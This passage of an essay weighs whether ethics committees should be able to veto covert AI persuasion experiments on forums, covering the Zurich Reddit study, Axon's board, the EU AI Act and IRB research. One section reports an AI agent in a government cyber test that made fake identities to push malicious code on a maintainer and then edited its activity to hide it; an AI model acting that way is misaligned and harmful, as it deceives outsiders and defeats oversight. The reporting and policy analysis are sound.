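In both projects, people volunteered their data, and the company objected on privacy grounds. The objection had some basis, because an advertisement or post in one person's feed may reveal something about someone else. But the company would have been judging whether research on itself could continue.

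The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends the right to study technology's effects on society, called the Zurich experiment plainly unethical in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). But the Coalition also warned that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict scientists. After Facebook's mood experiment and the Cambridge Analytica affair, it wrote, companies cited unethical research and users' privacy when they restricted and threatened scientists, while continuing their own experiments on users.

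The Coalition speaks for researchers, so it has an interest in keeping platforms open to them. But it also called on ethics boards and journals to be more vigilant, and on companies and regulators to make experiments on the public transparent, whoever runs them. It evidently saw no conflict between resisting the platforms and asking communities for permission, since its recommended resources include a policy for researchers written by the history subreddit r/AskHistorians and a project for community-led experiments.

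An independent audit and a covert persuasion experiment may both break a site's terms of service, but the violations harm different people. A rule against misleading impersonation protects Dana, while a rule against automated data collection may protect her too or may mainly protect the company from scrutiny. An ethics committee can ask whom the broken rule protected and whether those people have agreed. The Ad Observatory's volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, but the people nightroute answered had not agreed to anything.

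Some studies test a platform but also involve its users. Suppose a team wants to know how many AI accounts Reddit fails to detect. Reddit might dislike the answer, which is a reason not to let it block the study, but accounts that argue with real people about rape or immigration would be using those people to test the company's detection. The team could instead use accounts that post bland messages in a community whose moderators have agreed, so that the only harm would be embarrassment to the company.

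### Veto, consultation or evidence

A community's refusal should stop a study that secretly puts AI participants into its conversations. Moderators can refuse on the community's behalf if they have the ordinary authority to decide who may take part, even if they don't represent every member's wishes. Their agreement should be required, but the study should also need participants' consent or a properly justified waiver. Because moderators often can't detect a team that ignores them, the ethics committee should require their written permission before approving the study. An institution that can discipline the researchers would then enforce the moderators' refusal, provided its decisions are binding.

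This rule would prevent some valuable research. A forum that spreads hatred could keep disguised AI out, and researchers would have to use labelled bots, willing volunteers or old posts instead. It still seems better to lose a few studies than to make an exception for harmful communities, because many teams could describe the people they want to persuade as harmful, and each team would then be deciding whose forum deserves respect.

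For research that only reads public posts, or that examines how moderators themselves behave, a duty to consult is enough. Sen and colleagues report a similar principle from medical challenge studies, that the amount of public engagement should be proportional to the risk and that some studies need none. If the British team had consulted the schizophrenia forum, it would have learned about the forum's rule and why members cared about it. A committee could still have approved the study over the moderators' objection, but it would have had to explain why.

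The committee should hear the platform's objection as evidence. Reddit might know that a similar experiment had upset users, or that a team's plan would expose private data, and the committee would miss this if it never asked. Reddit can also ban any of the study's accounts it finds, so it hardly needs a formal veto to defend itself. It should not have the power to make a university forbid a study because the results might embarrass the company.

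## Studies by companies and governments, and what the law forbids

A university can discipline a researcher who ignores a forum's refusal. A company that runs the same experiment answers to no outside body unless it has arranged one or a law applies. Government testers follow their own country's rules.

### Who falls outside university review

The Common Rule covers research that the US federal government conducts or supports, including research by companies. A chatbot company that takes a federal grant to study its users, or a federal agency that experiments on people, therefore needs an IRB's approval unless the study is exempt. A company that pays for its own experiment usually doesn't need that approval. Neither does a foreign body such as the UK AI Security Institute, unless American federal money supports the research.

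The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical trials of drugs and medical devices, which apply no matter who funds the trial. A start-up might therefore need an IRB's approval to test a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but it would not need approval to have a chatbot argue with the same people about bus fares.

Maryland law goes further than federal law by requiring anyone who conducts research on people to follow the federal rules, regardless of funding. A company that ran the nightroute account from an office in Baltimore would probably need approval, but it is less clear whether the law applies to a company elsewhere whose accounts argue with people in Maryland.

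Even then, the company might deny that it was doing research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that compares two chatbots to see which one keeps customers longer can call this product development, though Dana's conversation would be the same. Facebook's mood experiment was similarly said to serve internal purposes.

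Companies can still seek review voluntarily, from a commercial IRB or from their own board, like the one at the UK AI Security Institute. But a company that sets up its own board usually decides what to show it and whether to follow its advice.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board advised on products and did not review research on people, but Axon could ignore its advice, just as the Zurich researchers could ignore their committee's. The board's work still led Axon to ban facial recognition on its body cameras, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

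In spring 2022, after more than a year of discussion, Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four to recommend that the company not proceed with a pilot study of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used the drones only where one might spare an officer from firing a gun. Members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

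On 2 June, nine days after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a very different plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, alongside surveillance cameras that streamed live video. The board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board, which its operating principles required.

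Four days later, nine members resigned: Friedman, Miles Brundage, Jennifer Lynch, Ryan Calo, Chris Harris, Danielle Citron, Mecole McBride, Wael Abd-Almageed and Rebekah Delsol. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had voted for it. They wrote that they had all joined knowing they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this time the company had broken its commitment to ask for it.

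Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). In a statement carried by Police Magazine, Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product".

The resignations therefore led to a pause that the board's vote had not, but board members can resign only once. In September 2022, Axon announced a new advisory council, led by one of its executive vice-presidents, to consider a limited number of products each year. By the following summer, the company had bought a maker of military drones and was again describing weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity. Axon did not directly answer when The Markup asked whether the new council was advising on armed drones.

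A binding vote on the pilot would not have been enough to stop the announcement, because Axon replaced the pilot with a more ambitious plan. Axon would also have needed to be required to submit the new plan and wait for an answer. In practice the board's strongest power was publicity. Its members published reports and openly explained their resignations, which the Zurich committee's duty of secrecy seems to rule out. Publicity is less useful against a covert persuasion experiment, because the company has strong reasons to keep it secret. An adviser who objected publicly would have to reveal the experiment, possibly in breach of a confidentiality agreement.

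Calo, a law professor, later told The Markup that commercial pressure can easily override ethics because ethics is not legally binding. "Law needs to be a backstop," he said.

### AI agents that reached people outside a test

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can reach people who were never meant to be part of a test. In July 2026, an agent in a British government test tried to deceive people who had nothing to do with its task, although the test was not a study of persuasion.

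The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. It deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

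This maintainer was in much the same position as the Linux developers whom the Minnesota researchers had deceived, except that nobody at AISI had intended to test anyone.

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI does not describe any prior ethics review on behalf of people outside the test, and nobody had instructed the agents to avoid manipulating people. The behaviour began on 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and they stopped the runs within about an hour.

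An ethics committee might well have allowed this test or declined to review it. AISI did not plan to collect information about anyone, so the test would have had no human subjects under the Common Rule's definition. Minnesota's board had reached that conclusion even about an experiment that deliberately deceived maintainers.

AISI has since worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the people affected. It now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also plans an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In its report, AISI was not yet certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, so testers can't rely on a model to avoid affecting people outside the test.

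Anthropic also changed its testing after its agents took unauthorised actions earlier in 2026. It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it had disclosed in July, and briefly paused its own tests of such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops an agent if it aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier might not catch an agent that contacts strangers using access it already has.

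Both organisations responded mainly with technical controls. That makes sense for accidents, because a committee can't review a deception that nobody planned. Controls that stop an agent mid-task would also help in a planned persuasion study, where reviewers can't read the model's replies in advance. But people who design a covert study plan to deceive strangers, so they can't justify skipping review by saying the deception was unforeseen.

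### The European duty to disclose an AI

The European Union's AI Act applies to both universities and companies. Its *Article 2* also covers foreign providers and deployers if their AI system's output is used in the Union. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses one professionally. A Swiss team that posted on a forum with readers in the Union would probably be covered, unless it qualified for an exclusion.

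Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended the Act a month earlier. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, the changes postponed most rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 or August 2028 but left Article 50 largely untouched. Article 50's only grace period, for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, ended on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty to inform people did not yet apply when the Zurich accounts stopped posting in March 2025.

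The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they list AI bots on social networks among the systems the duty covers. A notice buried in a website's terms and conditions does not satisfy the duty. The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. If nightroute counted as an agent, Dana would learn that it was a machine and that a university or company was behind it, but not necessarily that she was in an experiment.

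The Zurich researchers said a person checked and posted each message, and a covert team might try to avoid the duty in the same way. The Commission accepts that the duty does not cover AI text that people have properly reviewed and sent as the "main interlocutors", but it warns against using human review to get around the rule. It is hard to call someone Dana's main interlocutor if they only approved messages that an AI wrote as an invented bus driver.

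Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission reads this to include opinions on politics and public services, so a comment about bus fares on an open forum could qualify. The duty doesn't apply if someone has reviewed the substance of the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. However, the Commission thinks the public should be able to easily find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible, and publishing those would make it hard for a team to stay covert.

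### The exclusions for research

A university may be exempt from all of these duties. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific work, or to their output. For example, the European Commission says researchers do not have to disclose that a speaker is an AI when they are testing whether people can tell it from a human in spoken conversation. A university team that built forum accounts purely to study persuasion could make a similar argument.

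Whether it would succeed depends partly on the words "specifically developed". Such a team would probably use a commercial language model, and a recital of the EU AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) keeps AI systems that were not specifically developed for research under the Act, even when they are used in research. The team could reply that its "system" was the software it had built around the model. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

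Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* calls this the development-phase exemption, to distinguish it from the scientific-use exemption in Article 2(6). The development-phase exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not use it to test an unreleased chatbot on Dana's forum. The text of the scientific-use exemption does not include this limit.

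The scientific-use exemption depends on what a system is for, regardless of who runs it. A company's laboratory could claim it for a purely scientific study, and a university might lose it by using the same accounts to improve a partner's product. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, uncertainty about "sole purpose" and real-world testing may create loopholes, but reading the exemptions too strictly could hinder legitimate research.

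Researchers who qualify must still obey data protection law, which matters if they profile people as the Zurich team did. Under the recital, research should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but the exemption does not require an ethics committee's approval. European lawmakers have left much of the protection against covert academic studies to research ethics, without ensuring that ethics reviewers can reject a study.

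### Consent for real-world tests

The EU AI Act does require consent for some experiments. Under *Article 60*, companies and other providers may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before release only if the participants have given informed consent. The one exception is for law enforcement, where asking for consent would make the test impossible. Under *Article 61*, participants must be given clear information about the test and then consent before taking part. *Recital 141* gives the possible consequences for individuals as the reason for requiring consent.

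The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Suppose a campaign technology company wanted to test nightroute before a referendum on bus fares. It would need consent from Dana and everyone else in the test, and they could withdraw at any time. It would also have to send its plan to a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. The authority could refuse, but in some countries 30 days without a reply counts as approval.

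A covert test could not meet these conditions, because the company would have to explain the test's nature and objectives beforehand. The conditions are the closest the AI Act comes to giving anyone a veto over a persuasion experiment. They would not apply if the company only wanted to change opinions about fares when no vote was planned. They also would not apply to a university team that qualified for the scientific-use exemption, even during a referendum campaign.

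The rules on testing took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus widened the range of products that companies may test in this way but did not change the consent requirement. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the general date did not change. The delay to other high-risk rules may still make it harder to tell which systems authorities can treat as high-risk before December 2027.

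### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 has prohibited some AI practices since February 2025, so it was already in force during the last weeks of the Zurich experiment. One of its bans covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To break it, a system must:

- materially distort people's behaviour, or have that as its objective, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
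- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
- cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

Inventing a bus driver is plainly a deceptive technique, and it may have led Dana to a view she would not otherwise have held. But changing her mind about fares does not significantly harm her or anyone else. The ban would be more likely to cover an account that posed as a recovered patient and persuaded someone to stop taking their medicine.

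The 2026 amendments added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, but did not change the ban on manipulation. The Commission points out in its guidelines that telling people they are talking to an AI does not make a manipulative system lawful. However, a system covered by the scientific-use exemption is also exempt from Article 5.

### California's bot law

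California's 2018 bot-disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

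The law makes no exception for research, so on this point it is stricter than the AI Act. A university could break it by running nightroute among Californians shortly before they voted on bus fares. But most of the Zurich accounts' arguments would have been lawful under it, because they concerned neither a sale nor an election. The law also defines a bot as an account for which all or substantially all actions are not the result of a person, so a team whose members approved and posted every comment could argue that its accounts were not bots.

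### The same forum study by a university and a company

Suppose a university and a company each want to run nightroute on Dana's forum for four months, without a label or permission. The university wants to publish a paper about persuasion, and the company wants to improve a product it will sell to lobbyists.

| Rule | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Applies if a federal agency funds the study or the university extends the rule to all its research | Does not apply to a privately funded study, though Maryland's law might |
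| AI Act, Article 50 | Probably does not apply, if the system exists only for research | Applies, so the company must disclose the AI |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Probably do not apply | Require consent if the system is meant to influence votes |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably does not apply | Forbids the study only if significant harm is reasonably likely |
| California's bot law | Forbids the study only if it aims to influence a vote or a sale | Same |

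The university may have to submit its study to an ethics committee but can probably keep the AI secret under European law. The company has to disclose the AI in Europe but may never have to show its plan to anyone. Outside an election, an American company that kept European users out of its experiment might need neither ethics review nor disclosure. The difference is hard to justify from Dana's point of view, since what happened to her is the same whether the results go into a journal or a product.

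If the company ignored Article 50, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities would usually handle the case, but the Commission's AI Office would handle it if the company had built both the accounts and the underlying model, as an AI laboratory might. Article 50 does not require a provider to get permission before switching a system on, so the authorities would probably hear of the experiment only from a complaint, and Dana would have no reason to complain while she still believed the bus driver was real.

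## Arguments for and against a binding veto

The case for letting an ethics reviewer refuse a covert experiment, instead of only advising against it, has four steps:

1. People in a covert study cannot protect themselves by refusing to take part.
2. Researchers gain from the study, so they are poor judges of whether it should go ahead.
3. Advice alone does not reliably restrain them.
4. Therefore someone independent of the researchers must be able to refuse.

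### How well supported the premises are

The first premise needs almost no evidence, because it follows from what a covert study is. Samia Hurst told Horizons that participants do researchers a service, so researchers owe them an account of the risks, however small. Dana could not turn down a study she had never heard of, even though she could have ignored nightroute's reply. But the premise applies only to studies that hide something important. People who know what they have joined can leave, so this argument does not justify a veto over ordinary surveys and interviews.

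Researchers clearly gain from their studies, but it is less certain that this makes them poor judges of those studies. The evidence is mostly a few cases, such as the member of the Zurich team who read and approved comments by an AI posing as a trauma counsellor. Researchers also know their own studies best, and nobody hears about the covert experiments that teams considered and dropped. However, a conflict of interest is usually reason enough to bring in a second judge. Journals don't let authors review their own papers, even when there is no evidence that a particular author would cheat.

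The second premise also counts against many ethics committees. University committees consist largely of the researchers' colleagues, and commercial ones earn fees from the studies they review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reports in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that some policymakers worry that boards may put profit before protecting participants. Relias Media's *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research?* cites a 2023 paper whose title calls conflicts of interest in review boards "a threat to ethical research".

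The third premise has the least support. The Zurich researchers disregarded their committee and Axon disregarded its board, but Axon had earlier followed the same board's advice on facial recognition. Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers follow non-binding advice, and most may well follow it. But the premise is only that advice is unreliable, and a few clear failures are enough to show that. The teams most willing to ignore a committee are also probably the ones that most need restraint.

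Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. They show that somebody should restrain researchers, but a university could do that by punishing them afterwards. A reviewer with a veto might also be so erratic or slow that the public would be better off without one. The argument also needs the premise that refusing studies in advance does more good than harm, which most critics of ethics review attack.

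### When many boards review the same study

A veto looks arbitrary if the decision depends on which board reviews the study. In the early 1980s, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three research plans to 32 boards at major American universities, and 22 reviewed them. Each plan had serious ethical problems, a faulty design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a substantial number of boards approved the faulty designs. The boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms, but they didn't find the same defects.

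*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) provides more recent evidence from England. It compares the minutes of committees that had each reviewed the same study. In two exercises, the committees knew they were being compared. In the third, a research team submitted its plan to 12 committees without telling them about the comparison.

| Study under review | Committees | Refusals | Average consistency score |
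|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 6 | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share a bed with a parent | 20 | 5 | 0.35 |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 3 | 0.32 |

The consistency score is the share of a committee's concerns that more than half of the committees also raised. Scores averaged a quarter to a third, and only one of the 47 committees scored above a half.

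The refusals matter more for a veto. Two of these committees picked at random would have disagreed on whether to refuse the herbal medicine study about half the time, and on whether to refuse each of the other two studies about two-fifths of the time.

These figures probably overstate the problem. In the first two exercises, the committees could not question the researchers, and Trace and Kolstoe think some refusals would have become approvals if they had been able to. In the third, ten committees asked for a written response, and eight then approved the study. The score also gives all concerns equal weight, so a committee that alone notices a serious problem scores lower than one that corrects the same typing errors as most other committees.

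But the third exercise raises a problem for having boards judge covert experiments. All three committees that refused the study objected that it would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out. Two of them thought this kind of consent inappropriate for any randomised trial, while nine committees allowed it. The committees disagreed about when researchers may proceed without asking first, which is also the main question in a covert persuasion study.

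Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* describes a 2001 study in which boards often rated the risk of the same proposals differently. In the United States, a board can waive consent only if it finds the risk minimal, so one board might be able to allow the nightroute experiment while another could not.

Some disagreement is to be expected when people use judgement, and *Institutional Review Board Assessment* treats it as normal because boards are small groups dealing with difficult ethical problems. Making their decisions advisory wouldn't make them more consistent, though a bad decision would do less damage. The evidence of inconsistency is a good reason to give boards more specific rules and to let someone correct their mistakes. It also shows why a team must not be able to take a refused study to another board. If boards refused at the English rate of 30% and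 decided independently, a team that could try three of them would be refused by all three only about 3% of the time.

### Little proof that review prevents harm

Carl Schneider, a professor of law and medicine at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* that the American system of institutional review boards does more harm than good. He told Inside Higher Ed that there is no good evidence that the boards improve research or protect the people in it. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* places him among those who would abolish the boards, and mentions Markingson, a patient who died in a trial that a board had reviewed.

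Official evidence does little to rebut him. GAO reported in 2023 that the two federal agencies that oversee review boards had never assessed how well the boards protect people, although other official bodies had recommended such assessments since 1998. One of the agencies, the Office for Human Research Protections, inspected an average of seven boards a year between 2010 and 2021, less than 1% of those it oversees. In an undercover GAO test reported in 2009, one of three commercial boards approved a study of a medical device that did not exist. After the 2023 report, the office asked its advisory committee, SACHRP, how to measure the boards' effectiveness, and the committee made recommendations that October (SACHRP 2023).

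People who work with boards are much more positive. In a large American survey from the 1970s, 96% to 99% of researchers and board members agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. But these were opinions, and many came from the board members themselves. The same survey found that boards often rewrote consent forms without making them significantly easier to read or more complete.

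Defenders of review reply that nobody could run the decisive test, because it would require exposing a comparison group to risky studies without any review. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* adds that studying one board at a time would miss most of the benefit, because researchers who expect review plan their studies differently. That is plausible, but it makes the benefit very hard to disprove. Among the replies to critics of social science review, *Response to Schrag* (2012) justifies committees by their role in improving ethical practice, while *Social science and ethics review* (2012) concedes that empirical evidence of their benefit is lacking.

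If boards do protect people, they probably do it more by changing studies than by refusing them. At one American teaching hospital in the early 1980s, the board refused none of the 168 new plans it reviewed in a year. It postponed a decision on 13. Researchers revised nine of those and won approval, and dropped the other four. A board that can refuse doesn't often need to, because researchers would rather accept its conditions. The Zurich committee also asked for sensible changes, but it couldn't block the study if the researchers didn't make them.

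The lack of proof that review boards protect people also weakens the case for a veto less for covert experiments than for medicine. To show that a board protected patients, someone would have to know what a drug would have done to them. But when a board refuses to let a team deceive 500 forum users and the team obeys, those users keep their choice about whether to take part in research, and nobody needs a trial to establish that. How much the deception would have hurt them remains unproved.

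### Asking permission to speak

Academics have objected to prior review on free speech grounds for decades. In seventeenth-century England, an author needed a licence before printing a book. Hamburger (2004), in *The New Censorship*, argues that American research rules have revived this practice. A professor must get a board's permission even to ask people about their political opinions. Hamburger considers the rules unconstitutional because the First Amendment to the US Constitution generally forbids the government to license speech or the press. The government makes the rules a condition of research funding rather than imposing them directly, which Hamburger regards as a way around the ban.

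Schneider also argues that boards' incentives favour refusal. If a board approves a study that later causes a scandal, the university may face lawsuits and embarrassment. If it refuses a good study, little happens to it, because researchers don't want to antagonise the people who will judge their next application. The social scientist Chris Blattman thinks Schneider goes much too far, but he hesitated to post about the book for fear of offending the authorities, and he teaches students to keep their boards happy.

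Ethics review also takes time and money. The AAUP, the main American association of university professors, describes an observational study of treatment for drug and alcohol abuse that needed approval from nine boards. Getting it took nearly 18 months and 17% of the research budget. According to the researchers, the boards' changes made no discernible difference to anyone's protection. The AAUP's *Regulated Research* quotes the historian Zachary Schrag, who admits that "we cannot measure the research lost to ethics review" but is sure that some has been lost. The complaint persisted in 2025, when *Science Is the Thing* appeared in a journal's special issue on censorship in the sciences.

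Several scholars reject the comparison with censorship. Hamburger cites the law professor John Robertson, who has defended the boards as constitutional, and a 2001 AAUP report, which argued that nobody has a right to federal money without promising to protect the people they study. Hamburger answers that the system reaches well beyond funded research. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin defends review because of the harm research can do. When American officials proposed in 2015 to exempt most social science from review, she called it a major step backwards, because "there are forms of harm that are not just physical harm" (Social Science Space, *International Debate*, 2015).

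There is also little evidence that boards suppressed political research in the past. In a 1987 survey of political science departments, the chairs who responded reported that boards had approved 159 plans unchanged and 22 after changes, and had rejected none. But the survey is almost forty years old, and its figures can't show how many studies researchers abandoned before applying.

The objection is strong when a board polices interviews, questionnaires or the reading of public posts. It is much weaker for an experiment like the one on Dana. A board that refuses such an experiment stops the researchers from pretending to be a bus driver to someone who doesn't know she is in a study. Anyone can still argue for free buses, and the researchers can publish all of nightroute's arguments under their own names or test them on people who have agreed to take part.

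Schneider would instead treat researchers like doctors and journalists, who don't need permission for each treatment or question but face punishment if they do wrong. That works reasonably well when victims can complain. Patients know they have seen a doctor, and people in the news can usually find out who wrote about them, but Dana doesn't know she has anything to complain about. The Zurich researchers disclosed their experiment, but relying on punishment would give the next team a reason to hide theirs.

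Boards could still be biased. Schneider points out that social research is often politically controversial, which tempts boards to promote their own preferences. A board might refuse an experiment because its members dislike the policy the AI argues for, but say that it is protecting the participants. Requiring written reasons would make this harder to hide, and a rule could forbid boards from considering which side of a political question a study might help.

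### What boards know about AI and forums

*The Case against Ethics Review in the Social Sciences* also argues that ethics committees lack expertise. In the 1970s survey, 49% of social and behavioural researchers thought that their board made judgements it was not qualified to make, at least to some extent, compared with 21% of the social and behavioural scientists who sat on the boards.

Astral Codex Ten describes a biologist, Rob Knight, who planned to rub a cotton swab on one person and then on another to study how bacteria pass between people. Knight thought this was about as risky as kissing someone's hand. The review board feared that participants would catch AIDS, and it would not listen when Knight explained that skin contact doesn't transmit it.

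Boards may do no better with language models. Few of their members will know how a model might use a person's old posts, or what a delta means to the people who award it. Trace and Kolstoe's committees agreed least about the herbal medicine trial, which many of them found hard to judge by conventional standards. A covert AI experiment would be at least as unfamiliar. A board that doesn't understand a study may also wrongly approve it. *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) quotes an early warning by the sociologist Gresham Sykes that a committee might become "a mere rubber stamp", offering the appearance of a solution without the substance.

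Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to have been the main problem in Zurich. The committee gave good advice without needing to know about language models. Reviewers need technical help to predict what a model will write or infer, but much less to notice that a team plans to lie to people on a forum that forbids it.

### Manipulators face no review

A binding veto would restrict only the researchers who would publish what they learn. The company OtterlyAI ran a 60-day experiment in getting AI search tools to cite Reddit. It built four communities there and filled them with artificial engagement. The communities reached 240 posts and 1,485 subscribers, and AI tools cited them 474 times. Reddit then removed all four for content manipulation (Tousseyn, 2026, *Reddit GEO in 2026*). The company's account mentions no ethics review, and Reddit's ban ended the project. If universities can't study such methods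 in the field, the public may know less about them than the people who sell them.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that researchers should do what manipulators do. Criminologists can study burglary by questioning burglars and examining the damage, without breaking into houses. Persuasion researchers can likewise use old fake accounts, volunteers and openly labelled bots. Some manipulators also describe their own methods, as OtterlyAI did when it published its experiment as a study. A veto may therefore deprive the public of only the findings that require secrecy.

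### How many harmful studies must a veto stop?

Some arithmetic shows which of these objections matters most. Suppose that researchers in one country propose 100 covert persuasion experiments over several years. If they all went ahead, 80 would do more good than harm and 20 more harm than good. Without a veto, all of them would go ahead. The assumptions about the veto are these:

- The board wrongly refuses 30% of the useful studies, since 14 of Trace and Kolstoe's 47 committees refused theirs.
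- Every useful study that it approves loses a tenth of its value through delay. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites one national study that lost six to eight months to multiple approvals, and findings about AI go out of date quickly.
- A team that gets a refusal may be able to run a version with consent instead, which keeps part of the value.

Let *U* be the number of useful studies, *f* the share that the board wrongly refuses, *v* the share of value that a refused study loses, and *d* the share that an approved one loses through delay. If a useful study does an amount of good *B* and a harmful one does an amount of harm *H*, the board must stop at least

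$$K = U\,\bigl[f v + (1-f)\,d\bigr]\,\frac{B}{H}$$

harmful studies to break even. With no substitute for a refused study, *v* is 1. If a version with consent keeps 80% of the value, *v* is 0.2.

| | A harmful study does as much harm as a useful one does good | It does three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute for a refused study | 30 | 10 |
| A version with consent keeps 80% of the value | 11 | 4 |

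In the top left case, the veto can't be worthwhile, because the board would have to stop 30 harmful studies and there are only 20. In the bottom right case, the veto would be worthwhile even if the board refused 30% of studies at random, because it would stop six harmful ones on average and needs to stop only four.

How inconsistent boards are therefore matters a great deal if nothing can replace secrecy, and fairly little if something can. In the lower row, delay also does slightly more damage than wrongful refusals. An immediate decision would reduce the 11 to five, so a university that wants a defensible veto should make its board fast as well as accurate.

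Nobody knows the ratio of harm to good, but researchers could learn more about it because some harms are measurable. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment in which merely answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%. Most of the effect disappeared when people could choose between the conspiracy and another explanation. A board that knew this could ask for that format instead of refusing the survey.

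The calculation also leaves out the wrong done to people by using them in research without asking. Anyone who thinks this matters in itself would count it against all 100 experiments, including the 80 useful ones. Some of the useful experiments would then no longer be worth running, which would make the veto easier to justify. Someone who thinks it matters only when people get hurt can leave the numbers as they are.

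### Between advice and an absolute veto

Five proposals would keep some of a veto's protection while answering at least one of the objections.

| Proposal | Objection it meets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comply or explain | Boards restrain inquiry | Fails when the whole institution wants the study |
| Veto only over studies without consent | Boards restrain inquiry and delay harmless work | Disputes about what counts as consent |
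| Specialist national committee | Boards disagree and lack expertise | One body's mistakes affect everyone |
| Appeal against refusals | Boards are arbitrary and unaccountable | More delay, and more harmful studies get through |
| Power to halt a running study | Reviewers can't foresee what an AI will write | Someone must read the messages, and the first people have already been deceived |

**Comply or explain**, as at HfH, replaces a board's veto with a duty to give written reasons for overriding it, so no board can suppress a study alone. This meets the free-speech objection only by weakening the protection, since the final decision may stay with people who share the credit for the result. It would protect Dana better if the reasons had to satisfy someone outside the university, such as the moderators of her forum.

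Default rules would also reduce disagreements between local boards without taking away their judgement. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* suggests a default rule for low-level questions, which boards could depart from only by a deliberate decision. For example, boards might presume against invented biographies and explain any exception.

**A veto limited to studies without consent** follows most closely from the argument for a veto, because that argument's first premise is true only of such studies. It would exempt interviews and ordinary surveys, and therefore most of the research that Schrag and Hamburger want to protect. Switzerland already has a partial model. The University of Basel requires staff to submit certain kinds of research to its *University Ethics Committee*, such as projects involving minors or vulnerable people, and review of the rest is optional. Requiring review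 doesn't by itself give the committee a veto, however. The committee also doesn't review bachelor's and master's projects (University of Basel, 2025), although a student can run a few forum accounts as easily as a professor can.

Researchers would also have a reason to write vague consent forms. Participants in the eight-week chatbot experiment had agreed to see persuasive information, but not to use an assistant secretly instructed to argue against them. A narrow veto would miss that experiment unless it covered studies that hide something likely to change people's minds about taking part.

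**A specialist national committee** could include people who understand language models and people who run online communities. It would see every covert experiment in the country, so it could build precedents, and a team it refused could not apply to another committee. It could also settle quickly whether a study needs review. Swiss medical committees already answer such questions. *Uncertainties about the need for ethics approval in Switzerland* (2020) covers 271 enquiries from a six-month period, and the committees found 78.6% of them to be outside their jurisdiction. In a survey, 93% of the researchers who replied agreed with the decision, though most had just been told that they didn't need to apply.

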